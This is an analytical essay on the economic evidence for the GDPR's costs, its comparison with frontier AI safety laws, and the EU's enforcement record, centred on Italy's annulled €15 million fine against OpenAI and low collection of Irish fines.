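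*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from the technology think tank ITIF, urges developing countries to reject EU-style AI rules, arguing that GDPR-style laws have held back their economies. Some of its evidence doesn't fit this argument. It cites estimates that data restrictions cut output in South Africa and Indonesia between 2013 and 2018, but nearly all of that period came before the GDPR took effect.

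### How economists estimate the effect

Most of the better evidence on the GDPR's cost comes from a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed after May 2018 for firms the law affects. They then subtract the change over the same period for similar firms it affects less or not at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors made 100 deals a month with EU start-ups before the GDPR and 90 afterwards, while deals with American start-ups rose from 200 to 240. American deals grew by 20%, so without the law one might have expected EU deals to rise to 120. The estimated effect is a loss of 30 deals, or 25%, although EU deals fell by only 10%. The same estimate could come from a year in which EU deals grew, if American deals grew much faster.

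The method assumes that the EU would have followed the American trend without the GDPR, so a tax cut or an investment boom in the United States at the same time would distort the result. The GDPR also binds American firms that serve Europeans, so the comparison group bears some of the cost, which makes the estimate too small. The opposite error occurs if the law leads an investor to back a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, because the gap between the two regions widens by two deals although Europe has lost only one.

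### Venture investment

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in EU and US technology companies from July 2017 to September 2018. It estimates that the GDPR reduced the number of deals per week by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. Its estimate of the resulting job losses ranges from about 3,600 to almost 30,000, which is too wide to show much about the effect on employment.

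The published version of the study covers a longer period, from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, reports that monthly EU deals fell 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was larger for companies that rely heavily on data (about 31%) and for early-stage deals (34%). It was also larger for companies selling to consumers than for those selling to businesses. This pattern makes the GDPR a more plausible cause, because a general slowdown in Europe would not necessarily hit data companies hardest. The researchers found similar results when comparing the EU with the rest of the world outside the United States, so money moving from Europe to America is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the effect was strongest in the first six months, and only part of it persisted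 over the next six.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) narrowed the earlier finding in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* by separating deals according to where the lead investor was based, using data from 2014 to 2019. EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals with US companies. Deals led by EU investors fell by about 13%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. American investors also became more willing to join deals led by European investors, and the probability of a joint EU-US deal rose by about 37%.

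The researchers' explanation is that the GDPR made European start-ups harder to assess from abroad. Investors had to judge whether a company's product was lawful before courts had settled what the law meant, and a local partner could help them do so. If this is right, part of the early damage came from uncertainty, which might fade as courts and regulators clarify the law. The data end in 2019, which is too early to show whether the uncertainty faded.

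### Apps

The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut launches of new ones by 47.2%.

Their model of a developer's decision is simple. Before the GDPR, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue, *r*, is greater than the cost of developing it, *C₀*. The law raises that cost to *C₁* and reduces revenue by *Δ*, for example because some users refuse targeted advertising. The developer now launches the app only if

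*r − Δ > C₁.*

Suppose a developer expects an app to earn €60,000 and cost €50,000 to build. If the GDPR adds €7,000 to the cost and removes €5,000 of revenue, the developer would spend €57,000 to earn €55,000, and so would drop the idea. The owner of an existing app has already paid to build it, so they only need to consider whether its remaining revenue justifies the cost of making it compliant.

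Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages launches also prevents some successful apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. They estimated that the drop in launches would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argued that the study mostly measured the effects of Google's own changes to the Play Store. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in late March, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, where the GDPR also applied, had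 no similar collapse. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after May 2018, much as it had in the period before.

Janßen and colleagues had concluded that Google's policy changes came at the wrong time to explain the spike in exits, but Kollnig and Binns think Janßen's team missed the most important change. The Apple comparison is especially hard to answer, because a law that made a third of Android apps unprofitable should have seriously damaged iPhone apps too. Changes to how Google reviewed apps and ranked search results could also explain some of the fall in new launches.

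The estimate of a third is therefore probably much too high. Janßen and colleagues' October 2019 survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey relied on developers' own explanations and missed anyone who had left the business. Kollnig and Binns themselves accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable.

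### Websites and data storage

Many websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that 27,000 leading websites reduced their use of these vendors in Europe by 15%, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review. Janßen and colleagues, summarizing the literature, write that the reduction was temporary.

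When websites use fewer vendors, fewer companies usually receive a visitor's data, which is what the law's supporters want. But the cuts can strengthen the largest vendors. A website that drops two of its ten vendors has good reason to keep the biggest, which offers the most services and can afford the best lawyers. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, reports that large firms with their own data gained market share after the GDPR.

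*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and finds that the law also reduced weekly visits, by 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after 18 months. The smallest sites suffered most, while nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors. The decline deepened as authorities began to enforce the law, and the May 2018 deadline mattered less. Assessments made soon after a frontier AI law takes effect may therefore miss some costs that arise only once firms expect to be fined.

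Demirer and co-authors studied firms' use of cloud storage and computing. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computation, according to Silicon Continent. Draghi's figure of a 20% rise in the cost of data appears to come from the same research. That figure describes the cost of one input, not a firm's total costs. If data made up 5% of total costs, a 20% rise in the cost of data would increase them by 1%.

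A fall in storage also does not necessarily mean that the GDPR has done damage, because the law is meant to make organisations keep less personal data. A retailer that erases ten years of old customer addresses loses little and does what the law intended. A hospital that gives up a useful research database loses much more, but both would count equally in a measure of storage.

Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, reviewed this literature and interviewed industry experts. They agree with earlier researchers that the costs are substantial and uneven. The experts said that firms' largest and most persistent expense was interpreting the law, more than software or security. Amazon funded the paper, and experts from regulated firms have an interest in emphasising costs, but the finding fits the 2025 venture study's emphasis on uncertainty. Decarolis and Firullo also note that cookie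 banners, perhaps the least popular feature associated with the GDPR, stem mainly from the older ePrivacy Directive, so people blame the GDPR for some irritation that another law causes.

### The missing value of privacy

The researchers measured what firms and users lost but did not put a value on the privacy gained, so these estimates don't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* makes the same criticism of the wider literature, in which researchers mostly measure economic effects instead of whether the law achieved its stated aims.

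Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although they note that part of the improvement continued an earlier trend. Their estimate of lost consumer surplus includes the loss from apps that users can no longer install, but not the benefit to users whose remaining apps have stopped passing on their location. If some of the missing apps made money by selling personal data, their disappearance was partly a benefit.

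Privacy is hard to value because a prevented leak has no market price. Decarolis and Firullo list the GDPR's overall effect on welfare as an open question. They also doubt that people have received the full benefit of their new rights, because many click through consent requests without reading them.

The benefits of frontier safety laws are even harder to measure than those of the GDPR. A developer can add up what it spends on testing, but nobody can observe an attack that a safer model prevented. Economists using the same methods they applied to the GDPR would therefore measure the costs of these laws well and the benefits hardly at all. The benefit might also be zero in almost every year and enormous in one, so a few years of data could make a useful law look like a waste of money.

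### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

Vance was right that fixed costs are hardest on small firms. A privacy policy and a lawyer's advice cost roughly the same whether an app has a thousand users or a million. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) repeats Draghi's argument that larger firms, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, while young technology companies may decide not to operate in Europe.

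Regulatory duties on frontier AI fall mainly on a few rich developers, so the same calculation gives a different result. The figures below are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

| | Annual revenue | Yearly compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small app maker under the GDPR | €200,000 | €10,000 | 5% |
| Large developer under a frontier law | €10 billion | €50 million | 0.5% |
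| New developer under a frontier law | €50 million | €10 million | 20% |

The large developer pays 5,000 times as much as the app maker, but only a tenth as much relative to revenue. Compliance would have to cost the developer €500 million a year for the two firms to spend the same share of revenue on it. In Janßen and colleagues' model, the GDPR stops the launch of apps that were barely worth making. A developer that expects a new model to earn billions will not abandon it over €50 million of tests and paperwork.

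Delayed launches, however, may cost developers more than paperwork does. If a required test delays a model that would earn €200 million a month, one month's delay costs four times the yearly compliance bill in the table, unless the developer recovers the sales later. Under the GDPR, by contrast, most firms can keep selling while they improve their records. Researchers who study frontier laws should therefore look at launch dates as well as compliance budgets.

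The comparison with the GDPR is most worrying for new developers. California exempts them from its heaviest duties because their revenue is too low. The EU's duties on models with systemic risk have no revenue floor, so a start-up that trains a sufficiently powerful model takes on the same basic obligations as Google. Vance's claim about incumbents has some force here. But measuring compliance costs against revenue exaggerates the burden on a company funded by investors. If the start-up spends €500 million a year on computing and staff, €10 million for compliance adds only 2% to its costs. The price of computing is a much higher barrier to entry than the law.

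In interviews, Decarolis and Firullo found that some small firms do not comply with the GDPR and face little oversight, while their large competitors pay the full cost of compliance. Frontier developers could hardly escape oversight like this, because there are so few of them and their models are well known.

### Costs for firms that build on the models

Small firms could still pay indirectly. Thousands of companies build products on models they rent from frontier developers, which may try to recover their compliance costs from these customers.

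Suppose the large developer in the table passes on its entire €50 million cost by raising prices by 0.5%. An app maker that spends €40,000 a year on access to the model would pay an extra €200, which is 0.1% of its €200,000 revenue and a fiftieth of what it spends on the GDPR in the same example. The developer might not manage to pass on the full cost, because a fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, and a competitor could keep its prices low. Prices could rise more in the long run if regulation drove some developers out of the market.

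Late access would probably hurt these firms more than higher prices. If a developer holds back its best model from Europe for three months, a European company that builds legal software has to use an older one while its American rivals use the new one, and it may lose customers to them. The developer's compliance budget would not include this loss.

Business customers may also make demands of their suppliers, as Microsoft did after the GDPR. A bank could ask a small software firm how the model inside its product was tested. Answering should be easier under frontier laws than it was under the GDPR, since the model's developer can write one document for everyone. Small firms would still have to read that document and answer questions about their own changes to the model.

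The studies of the GDPR give little support to the claim that frontier AI laws will drive many small firms out of business. They are more useful for assessing two narrower risks, that uncertainty will discourage investors and that fixed costs will discourage new developers.

### Arnal's case against divided enforcement

Judith Arnal, an economist at the Centre for European Policy Studies, thinks much of the harm comes from how the EU applies the GDPR. In *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025), Arnal compares the EU with the United Kingdom, which kept broadly the same law after leaving the EU but has a single regulator to interpret it.

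Her main example is Meta. In May 2024 the company told users that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, going back to 2007, unless they objected. It relied on legitimate interest, so it did not ask for consent. The privacy group noyb complained to 11 national authorities. In June Meta paused the plan across the EU at the request of the Irish authority, which leads on Meta's cases. It also paused the plan in the UK.

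The UK then moved faster than the EU. In September, Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK, after making it easier for people to object and giving them longer to do so. The British regulator neither formally approved the plan nor stopped it. In the EU, the Irish authority asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which national authorities coordinate. The board's opinion, published in December, set out general principles and left each authority to apply them to individual models.

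Arnal counts up to 46 different official views on a question like this, including those of 16 authorities in the German states and three countries outside the EU that apply the GDPR. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its model, for example, Italy's authority banned it while the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations. Arnal argues that large companies can afford to deal with such disagreements but start-ups often cannot. She wants the board to have more staff and the power to issue decisions that national authorities must follow.

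The British comparison is useful because the text of the law is roughly the same in Britain and the EU. But it rests mainly on one company's plan, and a faster answer is not necessarily a better one for the people whose posts Meta wanted. The statistical studies cannot settle the matter. Jia, Jin and Wagman's first study, for instance, included Britain in the group exposed to the GDPR, so it cannot show whether British start-ups did better under a single regulator.

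The GDPR's text is also hard to separate from its enforcement. Arnal herself calls many of its provisions vague, and 46 authorities can interpret vague rules differently. Decarolis and Firullo conclude that the law's economic impact depends as much on how the EU organises enforcement as on what the rules require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Draghi Dilemma* accepts Draghi's criticism of fragmented implementation but argues for targeted, evidence-based changes instead of a radical rewrite.

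If Arnal is right, frontier developers should have less of this problem, because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports a call to make enforcement of privacy law more centralised, with the AI Act as one example to follow. A single enforcer avoids the risk of 27 different answers, but it can still be slow or unclear.

Developers still face some divided enforcement, since the Meta case was about training an AI model. A company that satisfies the Commission that its model is safe may still have to persuade national data protection authorities that it trained the model lawfully. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) mentions unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act in its discussion of Draghi's report. The GDPR may therefore remain a larger source of legal uncertainty for frontier developers in Europe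 than the safety rules that people compare with it.

### Bradford on Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, the scholar who named the Brussels Effect, rejects the broader claim that regulation explains why Europe has so few leading technology companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes the gap mainly to Europe's fragmented single market, less access to venture capital, and much less success than the United States in attracting talented immigrants, along with harsh bankruptcy laws and a cultural fear of failure, which discourage founders from taking risks.

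Good evidence supports the role of capital. Jia and colleagues' 2025 paper puts annual venture investment over the past decade at 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. ECIPE, a think tank that favours open markets, supports Bradford on the single market in *Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough*. It gives the example of a French start-up that wants to offer AI-based legal services in Germany and must deal with national rules on legal services as well as the GDPR and the AI Act. Draghi himself, in his speech, also blames expensive energy, slow decisions and the difficulty of growing a company across 27 countries.

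Bradford's argument does not refute the venture studies, because it concerns why Europe was already behind the United States, while the studies measure a relative fall in European deals after May 2018. Europe's capital market was smaller both before and after that date, so its size cannot by itself explain the fall. The GDPR could have somewhat widened a long-standing gap without being its main cause. The two explanations also interact, since a region with little venture capital of its own suffers more when American investors pull back.

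Draghi said that American developers produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three. The AI Act's duties for such models did not apply until August 2025, so the cost of complying with them cannot have caused that gap, although some developers may have worried about the law in advance. The GDPR was already in force in 2024 and may have made training data harder to use, but it also covered American developers when they used Europeans' data.

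## Italy's fine on OpenAI and the GDPR's enforcement record

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to block an AI developer from processing personal data, as Punto Informatico noted in *OpenAI* (2026). Its case against OpenAI began in March 2023 and ended three years later, when a court annulled the fine without deciding whether the company had broken the GDPR. Because the Garante was willing to act, its defeat is better evidence about the system in which it works than about the timid regulators often blamed by critics who call the GDPR weakly enforced.

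### The emergency order and the fine

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine.

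On 30 March the Garante responded to press reports by temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April after OpenAI offered to cooperate, but ordered several changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, describes these changes in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

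The Garante continued its investigation anyway. It opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and adopted its decision on 2 November, though it announced the result only on 20 December, as Chiara (2025) reported in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*. It found five breaches:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 leak.
- It had not proved that it identified a lawful basis for training its models before it began.
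- Its privacy policy told people too little about how it used their data.
- It had launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

The fine was €15 million. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

OpenAI called the fine excessive and said it far exceeded the company's Italian revenue at the time. Christakis also had doubts about the amount, because it came close to the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. But he thought the findings were hard to dispute.

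OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds before the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The court's reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing.

### How the one-stop-shop works

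The one-stop-shop gives a company's cross-border cases to a single lead authority, so the company avoids more than two dozen national investigations of the same conduct. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board issues a binding decision. In a case about WhatsApp, for example, other authorities objected to Ireland's draft, and the board required a substantially higher fine.

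Other authorities can still act alone to handle a case that affects people only in their own country, to take provisional measures in an emergency, or to take up a case the lead authority declines.

Italy can still fine foreign AI companies, as long as they have no recognised establishment elsewhere in the EU. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate and fine it. OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT. So was the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, when the Garante fined it in July 2026 for breaches that included an unclear privacy policy. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes the decision, and Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* gives the amount as €158,000.

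OpenAI incorporated OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. Incorporation alone did not give it an EU establishment under the GDPR, which requires real activity through stable arrangements. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, almost 11 months after its incorporation and 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

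### Why the court annulled the decision

The Garante and OpenAI agreed that Ireland became the lead authority on 15 February 2024, but disagreed about who could punish breaches that had ended before then. The Garante sent Ireland its files on breaches it considered ongoing and kept its files on those it considered finished. It argued that the rules in force at the time of a breach determine which authority can punish it. OpenAI argued that the whole case should have moved to Ireland.

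The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that gains its first EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the court relied on a 2019 opinion that the European Data Protection Board adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding law, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide. Under the opinion, the company benefits from the one-stop-shop, and any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision. The Garante made its decision almost nine months after Ireland had recognised the subsidiary.

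Part of the dispute was about the word "mainly". The board had written that the questions in its opinion mainly concern continuing breaches, which the Garante took to exclude finished ones. The court thought the board had only described which breaches most often raise the problem, since a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one.

The court also saw a practical difficulty with the Garante's approach. If an authority's power depended on whether a breach had ended, a judge would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the authority could deal with it. Different authorities could also end up handling several breaches by the same company.

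The Garante treated the breach alleged in the training data charge as finished because OpenAI had not identified a lawful basis before it started training. But one could also describe the breach as continuing for as long as OpenAI trained on the data. Under the Garante's approach, the choice of description would decide which country handled the charge.

Finally, the court noted that other authorities had handed their own files on OpenAI to Ireland after February 2024. Because it found that the Garante lacked the power to fine OpenAI, the court did not need to consider the other nine grounds. It therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had committed any of the five breaches. It left each side to pay its own legal costs because the questions were new.

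The Garante could challenge the ruling before Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation. In March 2026 it was not yet ready to decide whether to do so because it had not seen the court's reasons. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment, but the Garante may have filed an appeal that the timeline does not list.

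### Whether anyone can still punish the launch-period breaches

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue that the judgment may have left some of OpenAI's conduct without a regulator. The court held that Italy had lost its power to act, but it did not explain how Ireland could have gained power over breaches that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so Christakis and Monga doubt that this power extends to earlier conduct.

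The clearest example is OpenAI's failure to report the leak of 20 March 2023. The 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before the company had incorporated its Irish subsidiary, and Ireland had no connection with OpenAI at the time. Italy can no longer punish the failure unless the Garante wins an appeal.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It expects the Irish authority to take up all the alleged breaches, so that the case "merely changes hands". The board's opinion gives this view some support by referring to the transfer of "any" pending case. The other authorities presumably also expected Ireland to act on the files they sent.

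Christakis and Monga have the better argument on the text of the GDPR. The one-stop-shop applies to cross-border processing, which the GDPR defines as processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI could use this definition in its defence if Ireland tried to fine it for a breach that had already ended, but breaches that continued after February 2024 are much easier for Ireland to pursue.

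The gap could also affect other companies, such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it. Christakis and Monga ask what would happen if DeepSeek established itself in an EU country a month before one of those authorities issued a fine. Under the Court of Rome's reasoning, all the pending cases would move to the new lead authority, even if that authority had no power over some of the conduct.

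PPC Land calls this a playbook for non-EU companies, which somewhat overstates how easy it would be to follow. A single judge made the ruling, and authorities in other countries don't have to follow it. A company would need a genuine establishment and would have to get it recognised before the first final decision. An authority that acted quickly could still issue its decision before then, and emergency bans remain available. Christakis and Monga want the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

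### Fines imposed and fines collected

DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey January 2026* (2026) counted €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between 25 May 2018 and 10 January 2026. Ireland accounted for €4.04 billion of this, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there.

In March 2026, after the survey came out, courts annulled OpenAI's fine and a €746 million fine on Amazon within a week of each other. If the survey counted both fines, the annulments removed about 11% of its total.

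Authorities have collected far less than they have imposed. For Ireland, The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that companies and public bodies had paid only about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. It gives these figures by year:

| Year of fine | Imposed | Paid by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
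| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |

The Data Protection Commission's own list (2026) does not match these figures exactly, but the difference is tiny compared with the billions outstanding. The list marks four fines from 2020, totalling €265,000, as collected, all of them on Ireland's health service or its child and family agency.

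The campaign group noyb often cites a 0.6% collection rate for fines and says that the Irish authority has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech". noyb brings complaints against these companies, so it has an interest in how people interpret the figure, but the figure is sound. The regulator's own data, released under freedom of information law, show that it had collected €19.9 million of the €3.26 billion in fines it imposed between 2020 and October 2024 (The Journal, 2024).

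The Irish regulator responds that it cannot legally collect most of the money yet. Under Irish law, nobody has to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is pending. It says most of the unpaid cases are under appeal.

This is a good answer to the accusation that the regulator has neglected to collect its fines. It also makes the collection rate a poor measure for comparing countries. In Italy, OpenAI had to guarantee the full €15 million to have its fine suspended, while an Irish fine isn't payable during an appeal. But the delay is still a problem, because a company fined in 2021 may have kept the money for five years and can earn interest on it or invest it.

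The consultancy Alliance Risk, cited by PPC Land, estimates that courts have annulled or could still annul €2.8 billion in fines, almost 40% of the €7.1 billion total. This is probably too low, because Ireland's unpaid fines alone come to €4.02 billion, or 57% of the total. Adding the Amazon and OpenAI fines brings the share to about two-thirds. The true share could be lower, since some of the Irish fines may be awaiting routine confirmation rather than an appeal, but appeals in other countries would raise it.

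### How few cases end in a fine

Only 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land. This rate alone is weak evidence of how strict the authorities are. A person who complains that a shop ignored a request to delete an address may be satisfied once the shop deletes it. EU case law does not oblige an authority to fine every breach, as Cyber Security 360 notes in *GDPR, otto anni di enforcement hanno cambiato le regole*. The rate would be more worrying if serious breaches were as unlikely to lead to a fine as trivial ones, but an average across all cases cannot show whether they are.

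Italy's caseload illustrates the pressure on authorities. In 2025 the Garante received 4,288 complaints, 2,415 data breach notices and 145,846 other reports, the great majority about telemarketing. It carried out 130 inspections. These figures come from Cyber Security 360's *I due vincoli che pesano sull'enforcement italiano del GDPR*, which argues that the Garante should use more branches of the police for fieldwork because it relies on a single specialist unit of the financial police.

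Authorities have a much better record with small domestic cases. StartupCafe's *GDPR* lists the court results that Romania's authority published for 2023 to 2025. Courts reached final rulings in 22 challenges to the authority's sanctions and decided 19 in its favour. Of those 19 rulings, 11 upheld fines in full, five upheld warnings, and three replaced a fine with a warning. The largest fine upheld was €11,000, on a bank.

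The Romanian results cover only a few cases in one country, but they count against the idea that judges are generally hostile to GDPR fines. A company has little reason to hire a team of lawyers over a €5,000 fine, but it can spend heavily on appealing a €500 million one, even with only a modest chance of success.

### The annulled Amazon fine

In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million for targeted advertising without proper consent. The country's Administrative Court annulled the fine in March 2026, a few days before the OpenAI ruling. Christakis reports that the court largely upheld the findings against Amazon but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault or proportionality.

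To fine a company under the GDPR, an authority must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. According to PPC Land, Luxembourg's authority had treated the breach alone as sufficient. Its decision was therefore incomplete even if Amazon had broken the law, and the court sent the case back to the authority to reassess.

Before an authority can fine a company for showing personalised adverts to users who have refused them, it has to work out why this happened. The company acted intentionally if it ignored the refusals to make more money, and may have been negligent if it failed to test its software. It might not be at fault at all if a supplier secretly disabled its consent system despite the company's careful checks. If the authority does impose a fine, it has to choose an amount that fits.

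The Amazon case is less alarming for enforcement than the OpenAI case. Luxembourg's authority can correct its reasoning and may fine Amazon again, though possibly for a smaller amount. OpenAI won because the wrong authority had acted, and the Garante could not have fixed that with better analysis. Luxembourg was the lead authority in the Amazon case and lost because of a mistake any regulator could make, so the case had nothing to do with competition between countries.

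### Slow inquiries and the new procedural regulation

On 21 September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million for unlawfully and unfairly using people's location data. It had opened its inquiry in February 2020, after consumer organisations complained, and the conduct dated from 2018 to 2020. Journal du Net's *La Commission irlandaise pour la protection des données inflige à Google* reports that Google has six months to comply. Google replied that the case concerned old practices, which it had changed substantially since 2019.

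The inquiry lasted more than six and a half years. Google may already have fixed much of what the order covers, if its account is right; otherwise, the affected users have been waiting for a fix since 2018. Either way, the decision came too late to influence how the company designed the features in question.

Other authorities have complained about Ireland's pace. Germany, France, Spain and Italy formally raised concerns about its enforcement record, according to PPC Land. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority for refusing to investigate a complaint about Meta made on the GDPR's first day. In September 2025 noyb criticised Ireland for appointing a former Meta policy director as one of its data protection commissioners. The appointment may reasonably worry complainants, but it cannot explain earlier delays.

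The EU has tried to speed up such cases with a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which will apply from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will have 15 months to produce a draft decision and can extend that deadline only once. It must first give the company preliminary findings that set out the facts, the evidence and its legal assessment. The company will have a right to see the file and a fixed time to reply.

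The deadline could make a large difference to cases like Google's. Clearer rules on the case file and preliminary findings may also prevent some disputes about whether a company had a fair hearing. But the regulation covers only cross-border cases. After a draft decision, other authorities can still object to it, and the company can appeal against the final decision.

Critics also feared that the regulation would slow enforcement. PPC Land warned in April 2025, when the text was still a proposal, that it could create about ten types of procedure. Nobody can test that warning until authorities start using the rules in 2027.

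A deadline for the lead authority would probably not have saved the Italian fine, because OpenAI had no lead authority for most of the investigation and the dispute was about which country should decide. The regulation's deadline would have helped after the transfer, by limiting how long Ireland could take to produce a draft decision. It would still be unclear whether Ireland has the power to punish the earlier conduct.

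National procedural rules can also undo fines. Italian courts have annulled some of the Garante's fines because it missed the 120-day deadline in its own rules for notifying a company of the charges. In July 2026 the Court of Cassation clarified that this period starts only once the Garante has definitively established the breach, and that the rules set no strict deadline for the fine that follows. This should save some future Italian fines from annulment, but it does not change procedure in other member states.

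### Changes that regulators won without fines

Counting fines misses some of the authorities' most effective work. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian ban in 2023, long before anyone fined it. The Garante had already obtained those changes when the fine was annulled three years later.

The Irish authority had a similar success with Meta, which paused training AI on Europeans' public posts from June 2024 until May 2025. By then Meta had improved its notices and made it easier for people to object. It had also added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and to filter personal information out of the model's answers.

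The social network X resisted more. In August 2024 the Irish authority applied urgently to Ireland's High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. X agreed to suspend that use permanently, and the case ended in September. According to Christakis, no lead authority had used these powers on AI before.

An immediate ban can put more pressure on a company than a much larger fine. In a hypothetical case, a company expects a €400 million fine, thinks it has an even chance of winning an appeal, and would not have to pay for eight years. If its money earns 8% a year, the fine's expected cost is equivalent to paying about €108 million today. A ban on a service that earns €40 million a month would cost the company €120 million in three months, and it could end the ban sooner by making changes.

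A ban deprives users of the service, and a regulator that acts within days may misunderstand the technology. A small company might also give in to an unjustified demand because it could not survive the interruption. These drawbacks are a reason to keep emergency measures temporary, as the Garante did with ChatGPT.

The strongest evidence that regulatory pressure had an effect is that, in all three cases, the company changed course soon after a regulator acted. The evidence is weaker for the general claim that such pressure made AI companies comply with the GDPR. Christakis says none of OpenAI's changes would have happened voluntarily, but OpenAI might have made some of them anyway as its customers became more concerned about privacy. Meta and X also made changes without a court deciding whether their original plans were lawful.

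A negotiated change binds only the company that agrees to it. Other developers can study what Meta did but can't tell whether the law required every part of it. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion gave them some guidance on training, and national authorities have published more. Formal decisions are much rarer. As of March 2026, Christakis knew of no final decision on ChatGPT's launch period apart from the annulled Italian one, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations in 2023.

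He suggests that political hostility to regulation may have influenced the data protection authorities, but leaves the question open. The transfer of files to Ireland is an equally plausible explanation for much of the silence on OpenAI. Ireland's fine on Google in September 2026 also makes a general retreat from enforcement less likely, though that inquiry had begun more than six years earlier.

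### Problems of data protection and problems of divided enforcement

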